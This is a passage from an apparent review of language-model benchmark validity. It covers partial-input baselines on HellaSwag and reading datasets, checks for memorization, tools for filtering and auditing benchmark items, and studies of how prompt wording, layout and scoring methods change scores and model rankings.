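In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 52.5% with the story and 55.7% without it, probably because the sentence itself narrows down the verb enough to make the story unnecessary. The story mattered more for missing names, where a stronger model's score fell from 74.9% to 50.6% without it.

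Names alone can be a cue. In Who-did-What, the answer is a person in a news article, and a model scored 52.2% without the real question, compared with 67.0% on the full item. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model had memorized facts about particular people. In the CNN dataset, which replaces names with placeholders, the score fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the real question.

SQuAD, in which the model marks the answer in a Wikipedia passage, did best in these tests. F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage. But the 4.0 is low largely because the passage was replaced with gibberish, and a model that has to mark its answer there can't make much use of what it knows. A current language model can write an answer from memory instead. A hockey fan can answer BoolQ's question about the San Jose Sharks without the passage. If a model does the same, its score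 is a poor measure of reading, even though the model hasn't exploited a flaw in the wording.

Kaushik and Lipton want every new reading dataset to include question-only and passage-only scores. They suspect that few datasets include them because a dataset paper is more likely to be accepted without unflattering results.

### The endings in SWAG

Zellers and colleagues ran similar tests on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, training and testing BERT on several altered versions of the dataset. BERT scored 86.7% with the full items and 74.8% with the endings alone. Chance is 25%, so BERT kept 81% of its advantage over chance without the context the endings were supposed to follow.

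They also shuffled the words within each ending. BERT's score fell by less than 10 points when it still had the context. With shuffled endings and no context, it still scored 60.4%, slightly higher than the best earlier models scored on intact items.

The shuffled result more strongly supports the researchers' view that BERT had mostly learned the style of the endings. Without the context, a model could still use some common sense to reject an intact ending that describes something absurd. Once the words are in random order, it is often unclear who did what, so the model has to rely mainly on the choice of words. But the researchers trained BERT afresh for each version, so the test shows only that cues in the wording were available. The BERT trained on full items could have relied on other cues.

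### HellaSwag without its context

The filtering that produced HellaSwag should have removed such cues, at least those that BERT could detect, but later models could still use many. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the lettered options from HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC without the question, after a few solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat the baseline of always giving the most common letter. The highest score was on HellaSwag, where Meta's LLaMA-2 70B chose the ending marked correct 58.5% of the time. This is probably because HellaSwag, unlike the other two, mixes human-written right answers with machine-written wrong ones.

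In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a revised version of their 2025 paper *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues compared each model's choices item by item, with and without the context. They tested ten models in the cloze format, then retested the two largest with a numbered list of endings from which the model wrote its choice. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same when the context was removed, and about 65% did when it was replaced with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

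The table splits the choices for some of the models, in percent of all items.

| Model and format | Right both times | Same wrong ending both times | Right only with context | Right only without | Two different wrong endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, cloze | 43 | 26 | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Pythia 1B, cloze | 32 | 39 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, cloze | 60 | 12 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B, cloze | 64 | 9 | 23 | 1 | 2 |
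| Qwen 2.5 32B, numbered list | 67 | 3 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 32B, numbered list | 45 | 5 | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Adding up the columns gives the accuracies. Llama scored 62% with the context and 47% without it, and OLMo scored 87% and 65% in the cloze format. Accuracy without the context also depends on the format. With the numbered list, OLMo still scored about 87% with the context, but only 50% without it.

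Without the context, the models tend to succeed on the same items. All ten picked the official ending on 18% of the items, and at least five did so on 50%. If they had been guessing independently, at least five would have been right on about 8%. On 25% of the items, no model was right, compared with about 6% if they had been guessing independently. So the models share preferences among the endings, including for some wrong ones.

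Nonsense in the wrong endings is one likely cue. A language model found some in 85% of items, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 64% on those items when shown the context. It scored 62% overall, which implies very roughly 50% on the other 15% of items.

### Longer endings

Chizhov and colleagues also found that the models favour long endings under the per-token rule. Later tokens in a text are easier to predict than the first ones, so long endings tend to have a better average. In half of the items, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the official ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

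But length is a poor clue to the official ending, which is the longest in only 23% of the items and the shortest in another 23%. Always choosing the longest would score slightly worse than guessing at random. Llama's preference for length helps it on some items and hurts it on others: it scores 72% where the official ending is the longest and 59% on the rest, for 62% overall. The preference is better described as a distortion caused by the scoring rule than as an annotation artifact. It could still affect a comparison between two models if one favours long endings more strongly.

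### Could the models have memorized the answers?

Chizhov and colleagues give two reasons why memorization isn't the main explanation, although a model that had memorized HellaSwag wouldn't need the context either. The first is that a model that had memorized an item should choose the right ending, but in many cases the models chose the same wrong ending both times. For three of the small models, these cases outnumber the ones where the model was right both times. The second reason is that the items on which a model kept its choice were no closer than the others to their nearest neighbours in HellaSwag's training set.

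The first argument is good for the small models but weak for the large ones, because wrong endings make up only 4% to 17% of the unchanged choices of Qwen and OLMo at 32 billion parameters. The second can't show whether a model was trained on the validation items, because it covers only the training set.

In their 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues also ran a more direct check. They kept the question but made the options useless by printing the right answer four times, leaving the options blank or removing them. Only a model that remembered the letter of the right answer could beat the baseline. Just one result did, by a small margin, so recall of the letter is not the explanation, at least for those four models.

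None of these checks excludes a third possibility. A model that has read WikiHow may find the right endings to the WikiHow items more probable, with or without the context, even if it has never seen HellaSwag. Those endings come from the public website, while the wrong ones were never part of any article.

### Do models ignore the context when they have it?

Chizhov and colleagues conclude from the 68% figure that the context plays no decisive role in about two thirds of the items, but the figure doesn't show this. A model could work out every answer correctly from the context and still be able to pick the official ending 65% of the time by style when the context is removed. Its choices would then be the same on 65% of the items, although it used the context on all of them.

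Two sets of mostly correct answers also have to agree often. With the numbered list, Qwen was right on 92% of the items with the context and 70% without it. Even if its mistakes in the two tests were unrelated, about 65% of its choices would match, and 70% did. For Llama 3.2 1B, the same calculation gives 36%, but 69% matched. We can therefore learn quite a lot from the agreement about how Llama chooses, but very little about how Qwen does.

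Items where a model picks the same wrong ending with and without the context are more revealing, because the context should have changed the choice. This happened on 26% of the items for Llama and on 3% for Qwen with the numbered list. The context also raised accuracy in every test, by 15 points for Llama and by 36 for OLMo with the numbered list. So small models in the cloze format often seem to choose based on the ending alone, while large models clearly use the context on many items.

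Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models that can answer from the hypothesis alone ignore the premise when they have it. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and got 70% accuracy from hypotheses alone and 91% with the premise included. Then they took test items that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had answered correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

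RoBERTa, with no further training, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, and about 75% of 300 items from a related task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A simple word-counting classifier scored 16% and 24%. This is good evidence that RoBERTa used the premise, even though it had learned from a dataset full of artifacts. It got only 42% right on items that the edit had changed from "might be true" to "definitely true", but that figure is rough because there were only 50 of these items.

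*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to more tasks and to prompted models. It reports that models given the full item may still rely on partial cues, depending on the task and the data. The RoBERTa result therefore can't establish whether models do this on HellaSwag. A similar test on HellaSwag would rewrite contexts, for instance so that the dog refuses to get into the bathtub alone and the woman's best next step is to climb in with it. If a model still chose the ending in which she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, the model would be ignoring the context.

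### Working out the missing question

Another defense of a model that does well on the options alone is that it may have inferred the question from them. In the four endings of one HellaSwag item, a man wraps a pair of skis, rips tiles off, holds a Rubik's cube, or starts pulling up roofing on a roof. Two of the four are about taking a roof apart, so a reader could guess that the text is about roof repair and rule out the skis and the cube. That takes some reasoning and isn't the kind of shortcut people usually mean by "artifacts".

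In a 2024 paper, Balepur and colleagues asked four models to write a question that would fit the answer options and then answer it. On MMLU and ARC, accuracy was close to that of the options-only prompt. On HellaSwag, three of the four models did better with their invented context than with none. In 11 of 12 cases, a model's own question helped more than a random one from the same benchmark.

The researchers then read the questions LLaMA-2 had written for 50 ARC items that it had answered correctly. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the question, and about 18 of those 43 questions (42%) meant the same as the original. No question matched in a similar sample of items it had answered incorrectly. When LLaMA-2's question was answerable but differed from the original, a person who answered it chose the official option 29.3% of the time, barely above chance. So the model sometimes recovers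 the question, but most of its successes must have another explanation, such as luck or an artifact. A model that can infer a question when told to also may not do so when it is only shown four options.

Newer models reason in writing before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. All 12 models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Written reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when the models also saw the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they didn't. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 Mini only slightly when the question was hidden.

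They also read 180 of the reasoning texts for ARC. Some models used shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns among the options or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered wrongly.

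A model could reach these percentages in two ways. It may infer the question and then answer it, or it may choose an option for some other reason and then write a question to suit it. If that option is correct, the question will often resemble the original. Balepur and colleagues confirmed that the texts mention cues planted in the options, and that GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its text more than 90% of the time. They still call the texts only soft evidence of how the models choose, which seems right.

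The defence has a more basic limit for HellaSwag. In the cloze format, the model never sees the four endings together, so it can't infer the missing context by comparing them. Yet OLMo scored 65% in this format without the context, more than it did with the numbered list. Its success must come from properties of the individual endings, such as their style, their plausibility as events or the model's memory of the real ones. This fits the results of the 2024 paper, where two of the three models tested did better when they had to judge each HellaSwag ending separately than when they saw all four.

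### Can the items be repaired?

The simplest fix is to delete the items that a model can answer from partial input. The first version of the HellaSwag study removed items that many models had answered correctly without the context. It also removed items with language errors, nonsense, wrong answer keys, more than one good ending, or endings that differ a lot in length. This left 1,525 of the 10,042 validation items, a subset called GoldenSwag.

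If the models used to filter GoldenSwag score low on it without the prompts, that is weak evidence that the filtering worked, because their correct prompt-free answers were used to choose which items to delete. Another model may find other cues in the endings. Gururangan and colleagues warned that filtering can also create new cues. Deleting all the contradictions that contain "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in hypotheses with the other two labels, and a classifier can learn that association instead. They suggest balancing such words across the labels.

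GoldenSwag also covers less than HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues no longer present it in their revised paper, where they caution that filtering would remove most of the items based on video captions and leave a narrow set of how-to texts.

Rewriting single items avoids that loss. One ARC question is about which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle. This is a single example, but it shows how a model's reasoning text can help a test writer find the cue.

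The revised HellaSwag study provides a software package, BenCheck, for finding such problems in other benchmarks. It compares the lengths of right and wrong options, counts how often the right answer is in each position, looks for language errors, and tests a model with the context removed or replaced by "Lorem ipsum". The table shows the last test's results for Google's Gemma 3 12B. PIQA asks which of two methods achieves an everyday goal, Global PIQA is a newer multilingual version, and WinoGrande consists of pronoun puzzles. The last column shows how much of the model's advantage over chance remains without the context, as a share.

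| Benchmark | Options | Full item | No context | "Lorem ipsum" | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 52.3 | 73% |
| PIQA | 2 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 74% |
| Global PIQA, English | 2 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 70.0 | 86% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 0% |

Replacing the context with Latin dummy text lowers scores more than leaving it blank does, by a further 12 points on HellaSwag. The dummy text may disturb the model's probabilities as well as withhold the context, so the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

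WinoGrande is the only benchmark here on which Gemma falls to chance, but the benchmark's format makes that almost inevitable. The options are single words, usually names, and nobody can tell which of two names is right without the sentence. The sentence itself could still contain cues, but this test can't detect them because it leaves the sentence out. Gemma also scored only 9 points above chance on the full items, so its score had little room to fall.

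Another BenCheck test replaces the right option with "none of the above". Across the four benchmarks, Gemma switched to the new option on only 5% to 8% of the items it had answered correctly, but on 24% to 32% of those it had got wrong. One would expect the opposite, since a model that can identify the right answer should switch when that answer is removed. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that some of the wrong options are acceptable and that some of the official answers are flawed. The format could also be responsible, since "none of the above" doesn't work as an option in cloze scoring.

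PIQA looks about as bad as HellaSwag in the table. Language errors are a possible reason, since BenCheck found them in the wrong options of 34% of PIQA items and in the right options of 13%. In Global PIQA, which people corrected by hand, the figures are 15% and 12%, yet the model kept even more of its advantage. The English part has only 100 items, so a few different answers would change that result. But if the result is reliable, reducing language errors isn't enough to make the context necessary. Some of the wrong methods may be bad ideas whatever the goal, and a model that rejects them for that reason is using the physical common sense that PIQA is supposed to test.

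## Experiments that change the wording and layout of the prompt

The tests in the last section remove part of the item. Other researchers keep the item whole and change the text around it, such as the instruction, the punctuation or the words the model has to answer with. They then check how much the score changes and whether it changes in the same way for every model.

### Instructions for the wrong task

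In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates, many of them deliberately bad, for RTE, the SuperGLUE task of judging whether a text supports a hypothesis.

| Kind of template | What it adds to the text and the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | A question that fits the task, such as "Are we justified in saying that" |
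| Moderately misleading | A question about a related task, such as whether one is a paraphrase of the other |
| Extremely misleading | A question about something else, such as whether this is sports news |
| Irrelevant | A stray remark, for example about overboiling bonito flakes in a stock |
| Null | Nothing |

They trained most of their models on solved items written in one of these templates, using between 4 and 256 items, and compared how quickly accuracy rose. For GPT-3, they instead put 16 solved items in the prompt. With every model, the irrelevant templates worked as well as the instructive ones. The misleading templates gave mixed results. T0, the instruction-tuned model from the makers of the Public Pool of Prompts, did better with the moderately misleading ones, while the much smaller ALBERT did better with the extreme ones. According to the paper's text, every model did significantly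 worse with at least one kind of misleading template, but the summary table shows no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest version of Google's T5. Null templates were usually far worse than all the others.

The solved items could account for much of this. A model that has seen 32 pairs of texts with their answers can work out the task from them, so a wrong instruction lowers its score only a little. But this doesn't explain the results of tests without solved items. T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, scored 78% on RTE when the prompt was a question about whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the RTE sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed that prompt would have scored 52.7%. Perhaps a model given two related texts and an odd question ignores the question and checks whether the texts agree. Still, T0++ made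 some use of its instructions, because on average it scored significantly higher with the instructive templates than with any other kind.

Webson and Pavlick tried 13 pairs of answer words and found that these mattered more than the instruction. With 32 solved examples and its best template, ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the text supports the hypothesis than when "no" did. Models also learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although the meaning is the same. The smaller T0 learned faster when asked a question unrelated to the task, such as whether the paragraph starts with "the", and answering "yes" or "no" than when given a correct instruction and answering "cat" or "dog".

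A good RTE score under a sensible template is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the instruction, though it may still be good evidence that the model can draw inferences, since a model can't get 78% on RTE by checking grammar.

Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, tested the smaller T0 model with 95 prompts, most of them borrowed from other tasks. On RTE, the median accuracy was 61.4% with RTE's own prompts and 73.3% with prompts from a set of multiple-choice maths problems. A dataset's own prompts did best on only one of the eight datasets. The ranking means little on WiC, the word-sense task, because every group of prompts in the main results scored between 50% and 52%, which is chance level. Prompts that listed the answer options also tended to do better than those that didn't. This may partly explain the RTE result,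 since prompts for multiple-choice maths problems are likely to list the options.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt. In a prompt with the fields "Passage: " and "Answer: " joined by two vertical bars, they call "Passage" and "Answer" descriptors, and the colon and space after each a separator. A format consists of the descriptors, their capitalization, the separators, whatever joins the fields and, if the item has a list of options, the numbering style. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same descriptors in the same structure. The researchers used only values that people use in real prompts, and they kept the instruction and solved examples fixed for each task.

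"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using 1,000 items per task and one or five solved examples in each prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the difference for Meta's LLaMA-2 13B reached 76 points on one task.

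Ten formats are a small sample, but testing 320 of them on 1,000 items would take 320,000 answers per task. The researchers' search procedure, FormatSpread, finds the extremes with far fewer:

1. It starts with a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new items, for example 20, and updates the distribution.
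4. It repeats this until half the budget is gone, then looks for the worst format in the same way, using what it has already learned.

If a model answers 15 of the first 20 items correctly in one format and 8 of 20 in another, the first format will usually get the higher draw and so be tested more. The second is still tested occasionally, in case its low score was due to chance. With 51,200 answers, the procedure came within 1 point of the true spread, whereas dividing the answers evenly among the formats missed it by up to 4 points.

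The researchers then ran FormatSpread with 320 formats on two models that were expensive to test.

| Model | How they scored it | Median spread | A quarter of tasks had at least | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | Probabilities of the permitted answers | 17.1 | 29.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Start of the written answer | 6.4 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

GPT-3.5's scores appear to vary less. The scoring method probably isn't the reason, because in the researchers' other tests, scores varied more when they scored the generated text than when they compared probabilities.

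The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it grows with the number of formats tested. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of the tasks. Chance also widens it. With 1,000 items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and ten scores that differed only by independent errors of that size would typically span about 5 points. Chance contributes less than that because all the formats share the same items. It still inflates the median spread of 7.5 points somewhat, but it can't explain a spread of 76 points.

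Some single edits had large effects. On a task of sorting passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the format with colons must have drawn the model towards particular wrong labels. Most edits had much smaller effects. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 11% of cases if they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, and in 24% if they scored the text the model wrote.

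No rule seems to predict which format works best. Lower-case field names scored 10 points higher than capitals on one task, while capitals scored 7 points higher than ordinary capitalization on another. When the researchers made two edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what would happen if the three accuracies were in random order. Improving a format step by step is therefore unlikely to find the best one.

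Most importantly for benchmarks, a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. Using the same format for every model, as HELM does, removes one source of unfairness, but that format may still suit one of the models better, and the evaluator can't tell from a single run.

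### Hundreds of paraphrases

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instruction and checked the results by hand. They kept about 240 versions per task for LMentry, a set of very simple language exercises, and 175 for BIG-Bench Hard, and tested each version on 100 items. The other 14 tasks came from a smaller BIG-bench selection, with 7 to 12 instructions written by people.

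To measure whether the instructions agree on the order of the models, they used Kendall's W. If *m* instructions each rank *n* models, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks of model *i*, then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every instruction gives the same order, and near 0 if the orders have nothing in common. Suppose two instructions rank three models 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2. The sums are 2, 5 and 5, their average is 4, and W is 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75.

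On the ten LMentry tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On BIG-Bench Hard it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, although one of the T0 models still ranked first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. Some changes in rank would happen by chance, because a score from 100 items can easily be off by 5 points. The rankings on BIG-Bench Hard may have been steadier because the researchers left out the smallest models and put an example of the answer format in every prompt. If the example steadied the rankings, some of the variation on LMentry came from models that wrote their answers in a form the grading script didn't accept.

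Some of the paper's most striking pairs of prompts are more convincing than others. Falcon 7B wrote a suitable word 81% of the time when told to avoid words that "contain" a given letter, but 19% of the time when the verb was "have", although the two instructions mean the same thing. In another pair, an older OpenAI model's score rose from 8% to 85% when a colon replaced a comma. The comma version has the form "Which word is a rhyme for 'car', 'star' or 'tree'?", which a reader could take as a request for a new word that rhymes with any of the three. The colon makes it clear that the last two are the options. The model may have been answering a different question, so I'd attribute the low score to the prompt as much as to the model.

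The prompts that come with a benchmark may also produce unusually high scores. For four OpenAI models on LMentry, the original instruction produced a higher score than the estimated average for its paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

### How the choice of summary can change the winner

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing many instructions and then summarizing the scores in a way that fits the purpose of the evaluation. This invented example compares two models on the same test using three templates, the first of which is the benchmark's own.

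| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean | Best | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 62 | 59 | 67 | 80 | 21 |
| Model B | 72 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 2 |

A paper that used only the benchmark's template would report that A leads by 8 points, although B's mean score across the templates is 4 points higher. A product built around one fixed prompt can use template 1, so A is the better choice there, provided its lead holds up on new items. B is the better choice when users will phrase things in their own way.

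Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best result by 1 minus the gap between the best and the mean. A gets 0.80 × (1 − 0.13) = 0.70 and B gets 0.72 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.71. This gap can be much larger with real models. On LMentry's rhyming task, the instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B and another open model, Vicuna 13B, tied for the best single result with 74%, but their averages over all the instructions were 17% and 15% respectively.

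The spread also affects how reliable the mean is. A's lead over B is 8, −8 and −12 points under the three templates. The average is −4, but the differences vary so much that its standard error is about 6 points. Three templates therefore can't establish that B is better in general. With 30 templates and the same amount of variation, the standard error would be about 2 points, and a 4-point lead would be some evidence of a real difference.

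### One model from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied several features of the prompt at once. They took 100 items from each of 78 datasets, including HellaSwag, and combined 13 phrasings of the instruction with different option labels, separators and option orders, with and without solved examples. This gave more than 6,500 prompts per item. They tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and published about 250 million answers.

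An OLMo model's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%, depending on the prompt. This range is poor evidence about the effect of wording, because the option orders include one that always puts the correct ending first and one that always puts it last. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with the first order and 0% with the second. The 99% score also suggests that position affected the results, because a small open model is very unlikely to beat the human score of 95.6% by knowing the answers.

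When Habba and colleagues averaged over all the other prompt features, the choice of phrasing changed the accuracy of Mistral 7B by 8 points. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrowed the range of scores, but the range stayed above 20 points on all the datasets the researchers highlight. They also found that a model gets some items right under nearly every prompt and others wrong under nearly every prompt. The overall score therefore changes because of the items whose results depend on the prompt, and a benchmark with many of those will be more sensitive to its template.

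### Seven ways to change a HellaSwag question

A different approach is to rewrite the question. *HellaSwag-Pro*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), contains 11,200 rewritten items, made from 1,600 originals in English and Chinese. In one of the originals, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole, and the right ending is that she stands and lifts the weight over her head. The seven variants of it are:

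| Variant | What the new item asks |
|---|---|
| Restatement | The same question in other words |
| Reverse conversion | Which situation most likely came before the lift |
| Causal inference | Why she lifts the weight |
| Sentence ordering | In which order the three sentences belong |
| Scenario refinement | What she does after deciding not to lift |
| Negation | What she will not do |
| Critical testing | What she does after postponing her workout, with "none of the above" as the right answer |

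People scored 95.6% on the English originals and 96.0% on the variants, while Alibaba's Qwen-Max fell from 87.6% to 62.6% and the open Qwen 2.5 72B from 72.0% to 47.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that all 41 models they tested are far from robust.

Of the seven variants, only restatement keeps the question the same, and the models had little trouble with it. The other six ask something new about the same scene, so lower scores on them aren't a format effect. They suggest that the models' knowledge of the scene doesn't carry over to related questions, which, if true, is a more serious criticism than sensitivity to format.

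The scoring makes this hard to judge. In the main test, Li and colleagues scored the open models in the cloze format, which doesn't work for "none of the above". The format also suits negation poorly. Negation was the hardest variant, with an average accuracy of 9.01%, which is well below chance, so something must have led the models to choose wrong options. For the barbell item, the answer marked correct is that the lady will not "swing and land in her arms". People are much more likely to write that someone will not lift a weight, so a model that predicts text well will assign a higher probability to the wrong options even if it interprets the word "not" correctly.

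Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In the printed example of scenario refinement, the lady decides not to lift the barbell, but the official answer is again that she swings and lands in her arms. Pulling the barbell forward seems much more likely.

Rewording the questions has affected scores more on other benchmarks than restatement did here. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrased questions lowered the accuracy of most models on six benchmarks but left their ranking largely the same. The models may have seen the original wording in training, or the paraphrases may be slightly less clear. Because the ranking changed little, paraphrasing distorts comparisons between models less than the layout changes that Sclar and colleagues made.

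### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the open models in two ways. The first was the usual comparison of the options' probabilities. In the second, the model wrote an answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the key. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of Google's Gemma 2 9B had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the 12 templates with the first method and 0.005 with the second.

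Gemma scored 90% under its best template and 25%, which is what guessing would give, under its worst, though its knowledge of science was the same in both cases. The wording of the templates may explain such gaps. One template tells the model to reply with the words "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will give "I" a high probability as the first token and the option letters almost none. If the evaluator compares the letters' probabilities at that point, the result is a poor guide to which answer the model would have written.

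Hua and colleagues also measured whether the models rank in the same order under different templates, using the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. An average of 1 means the order is the same under every template. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation for a pair of templates to 0.8. The last column of the table comes from a separate check in which three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

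| Benchmark | Rank correlation, probabilities or fixed rules | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions graded alike under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | No result | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. The paper also gives higher correlations for the judge, such as 0.90 on GPQA, but these include the three commercial models. Adding models that are clearly stronger or weaker than the rest raises the correlation, because their rank hardly changes.

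The judge seems reliable enough. Its verdicts agreed closely with the students' majority verdict on the three multiple-choice benchmarks (a kappa of 0.98 or more). Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA (a kappa of 0.67), where the answers are short phrases about long stories. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same results as Gemini when it judged ARC-Challenge.

The main weakness of the argument is that the multiple-choice comparison changes two things at once. One method uses the model's probabilities before it has written anything, and the other grades a finished answer. A model that writes may explain its reasoning first and get more questions right. Hua and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, averaged 37% by the first method and 56% by the second. That rise may come from better grading or from better answers. Separating the two would require grading the same written answers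 with both a simple extraction rule and a judge.

Benchmarks with written answers come closer to that test. On NarrativeQA, replacing a count of shared words with a language-model judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87, which supports the claim that crude grading exaggerates sensitivity to the prompt. On MATH, a program that could recognize equivalent formulas gave rankings as stable as the judge's. The grader therefore needs to accept every correct form of an answer, but it doesn't have to be a language model.

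GPQA supports the claim less well. Even with the judge, the rank correlation for the open models was only 0.50. The students gave Gemma's answers the same grade under all 12 templates on only 52% of the sampled questions. On the rest, its answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Its average accuracy can still stay steady, because when the template changes, the questions it newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong.

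The 52% figure is a strict measure because all 12 answers to a question must agree. If each answer had only a 5% chance of differing from the model's usual answer to that question, all 12 would agree on about 54% of the questions. Gemma's answers to hard questions may therefore vary only a little from one template to the next, though that is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. They make a good case that someone who reads a chatbot's answers will see much less variation between prompt formats than the earlier experiments suggest. But researchers who test base models usually compare probabilities, and format still affects those scores, whether the cause is the model or the scoring rule. Scores on a leaderboard that compares probabilities under a single template therefore still depend on that template.

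### Which questions and which models

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares how stable models' answers are on two kinds of question: those with a correct answer, taken from MMLU, ARC and a test of cultural knowledge, and those about political opinions and values. The study tested models from four families and measured consistency, the share of prompts under which a model gives its most common answer to an item. A model that chooses B under eight of ten prompts has a consistency of 0.8 on that item.

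| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Questions about opinions and values |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| All seven kinds of change | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The average over all seven kinds is low mainly because of changes to the order of the options, which the next section covers. For ordinary benchmark questions, a paraphrase rarely changes the answer, and a change of layout does so somewhat more often. Restatement also had a mild effect in HellaSwag-Pro. The figures for opinions may be lower partly because moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change, just as moving to "disagree" does.

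In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid different combinations of words in a question and measured how each combination affected the score that each of 50 open models gave to the right answer. They repeated this with templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators.

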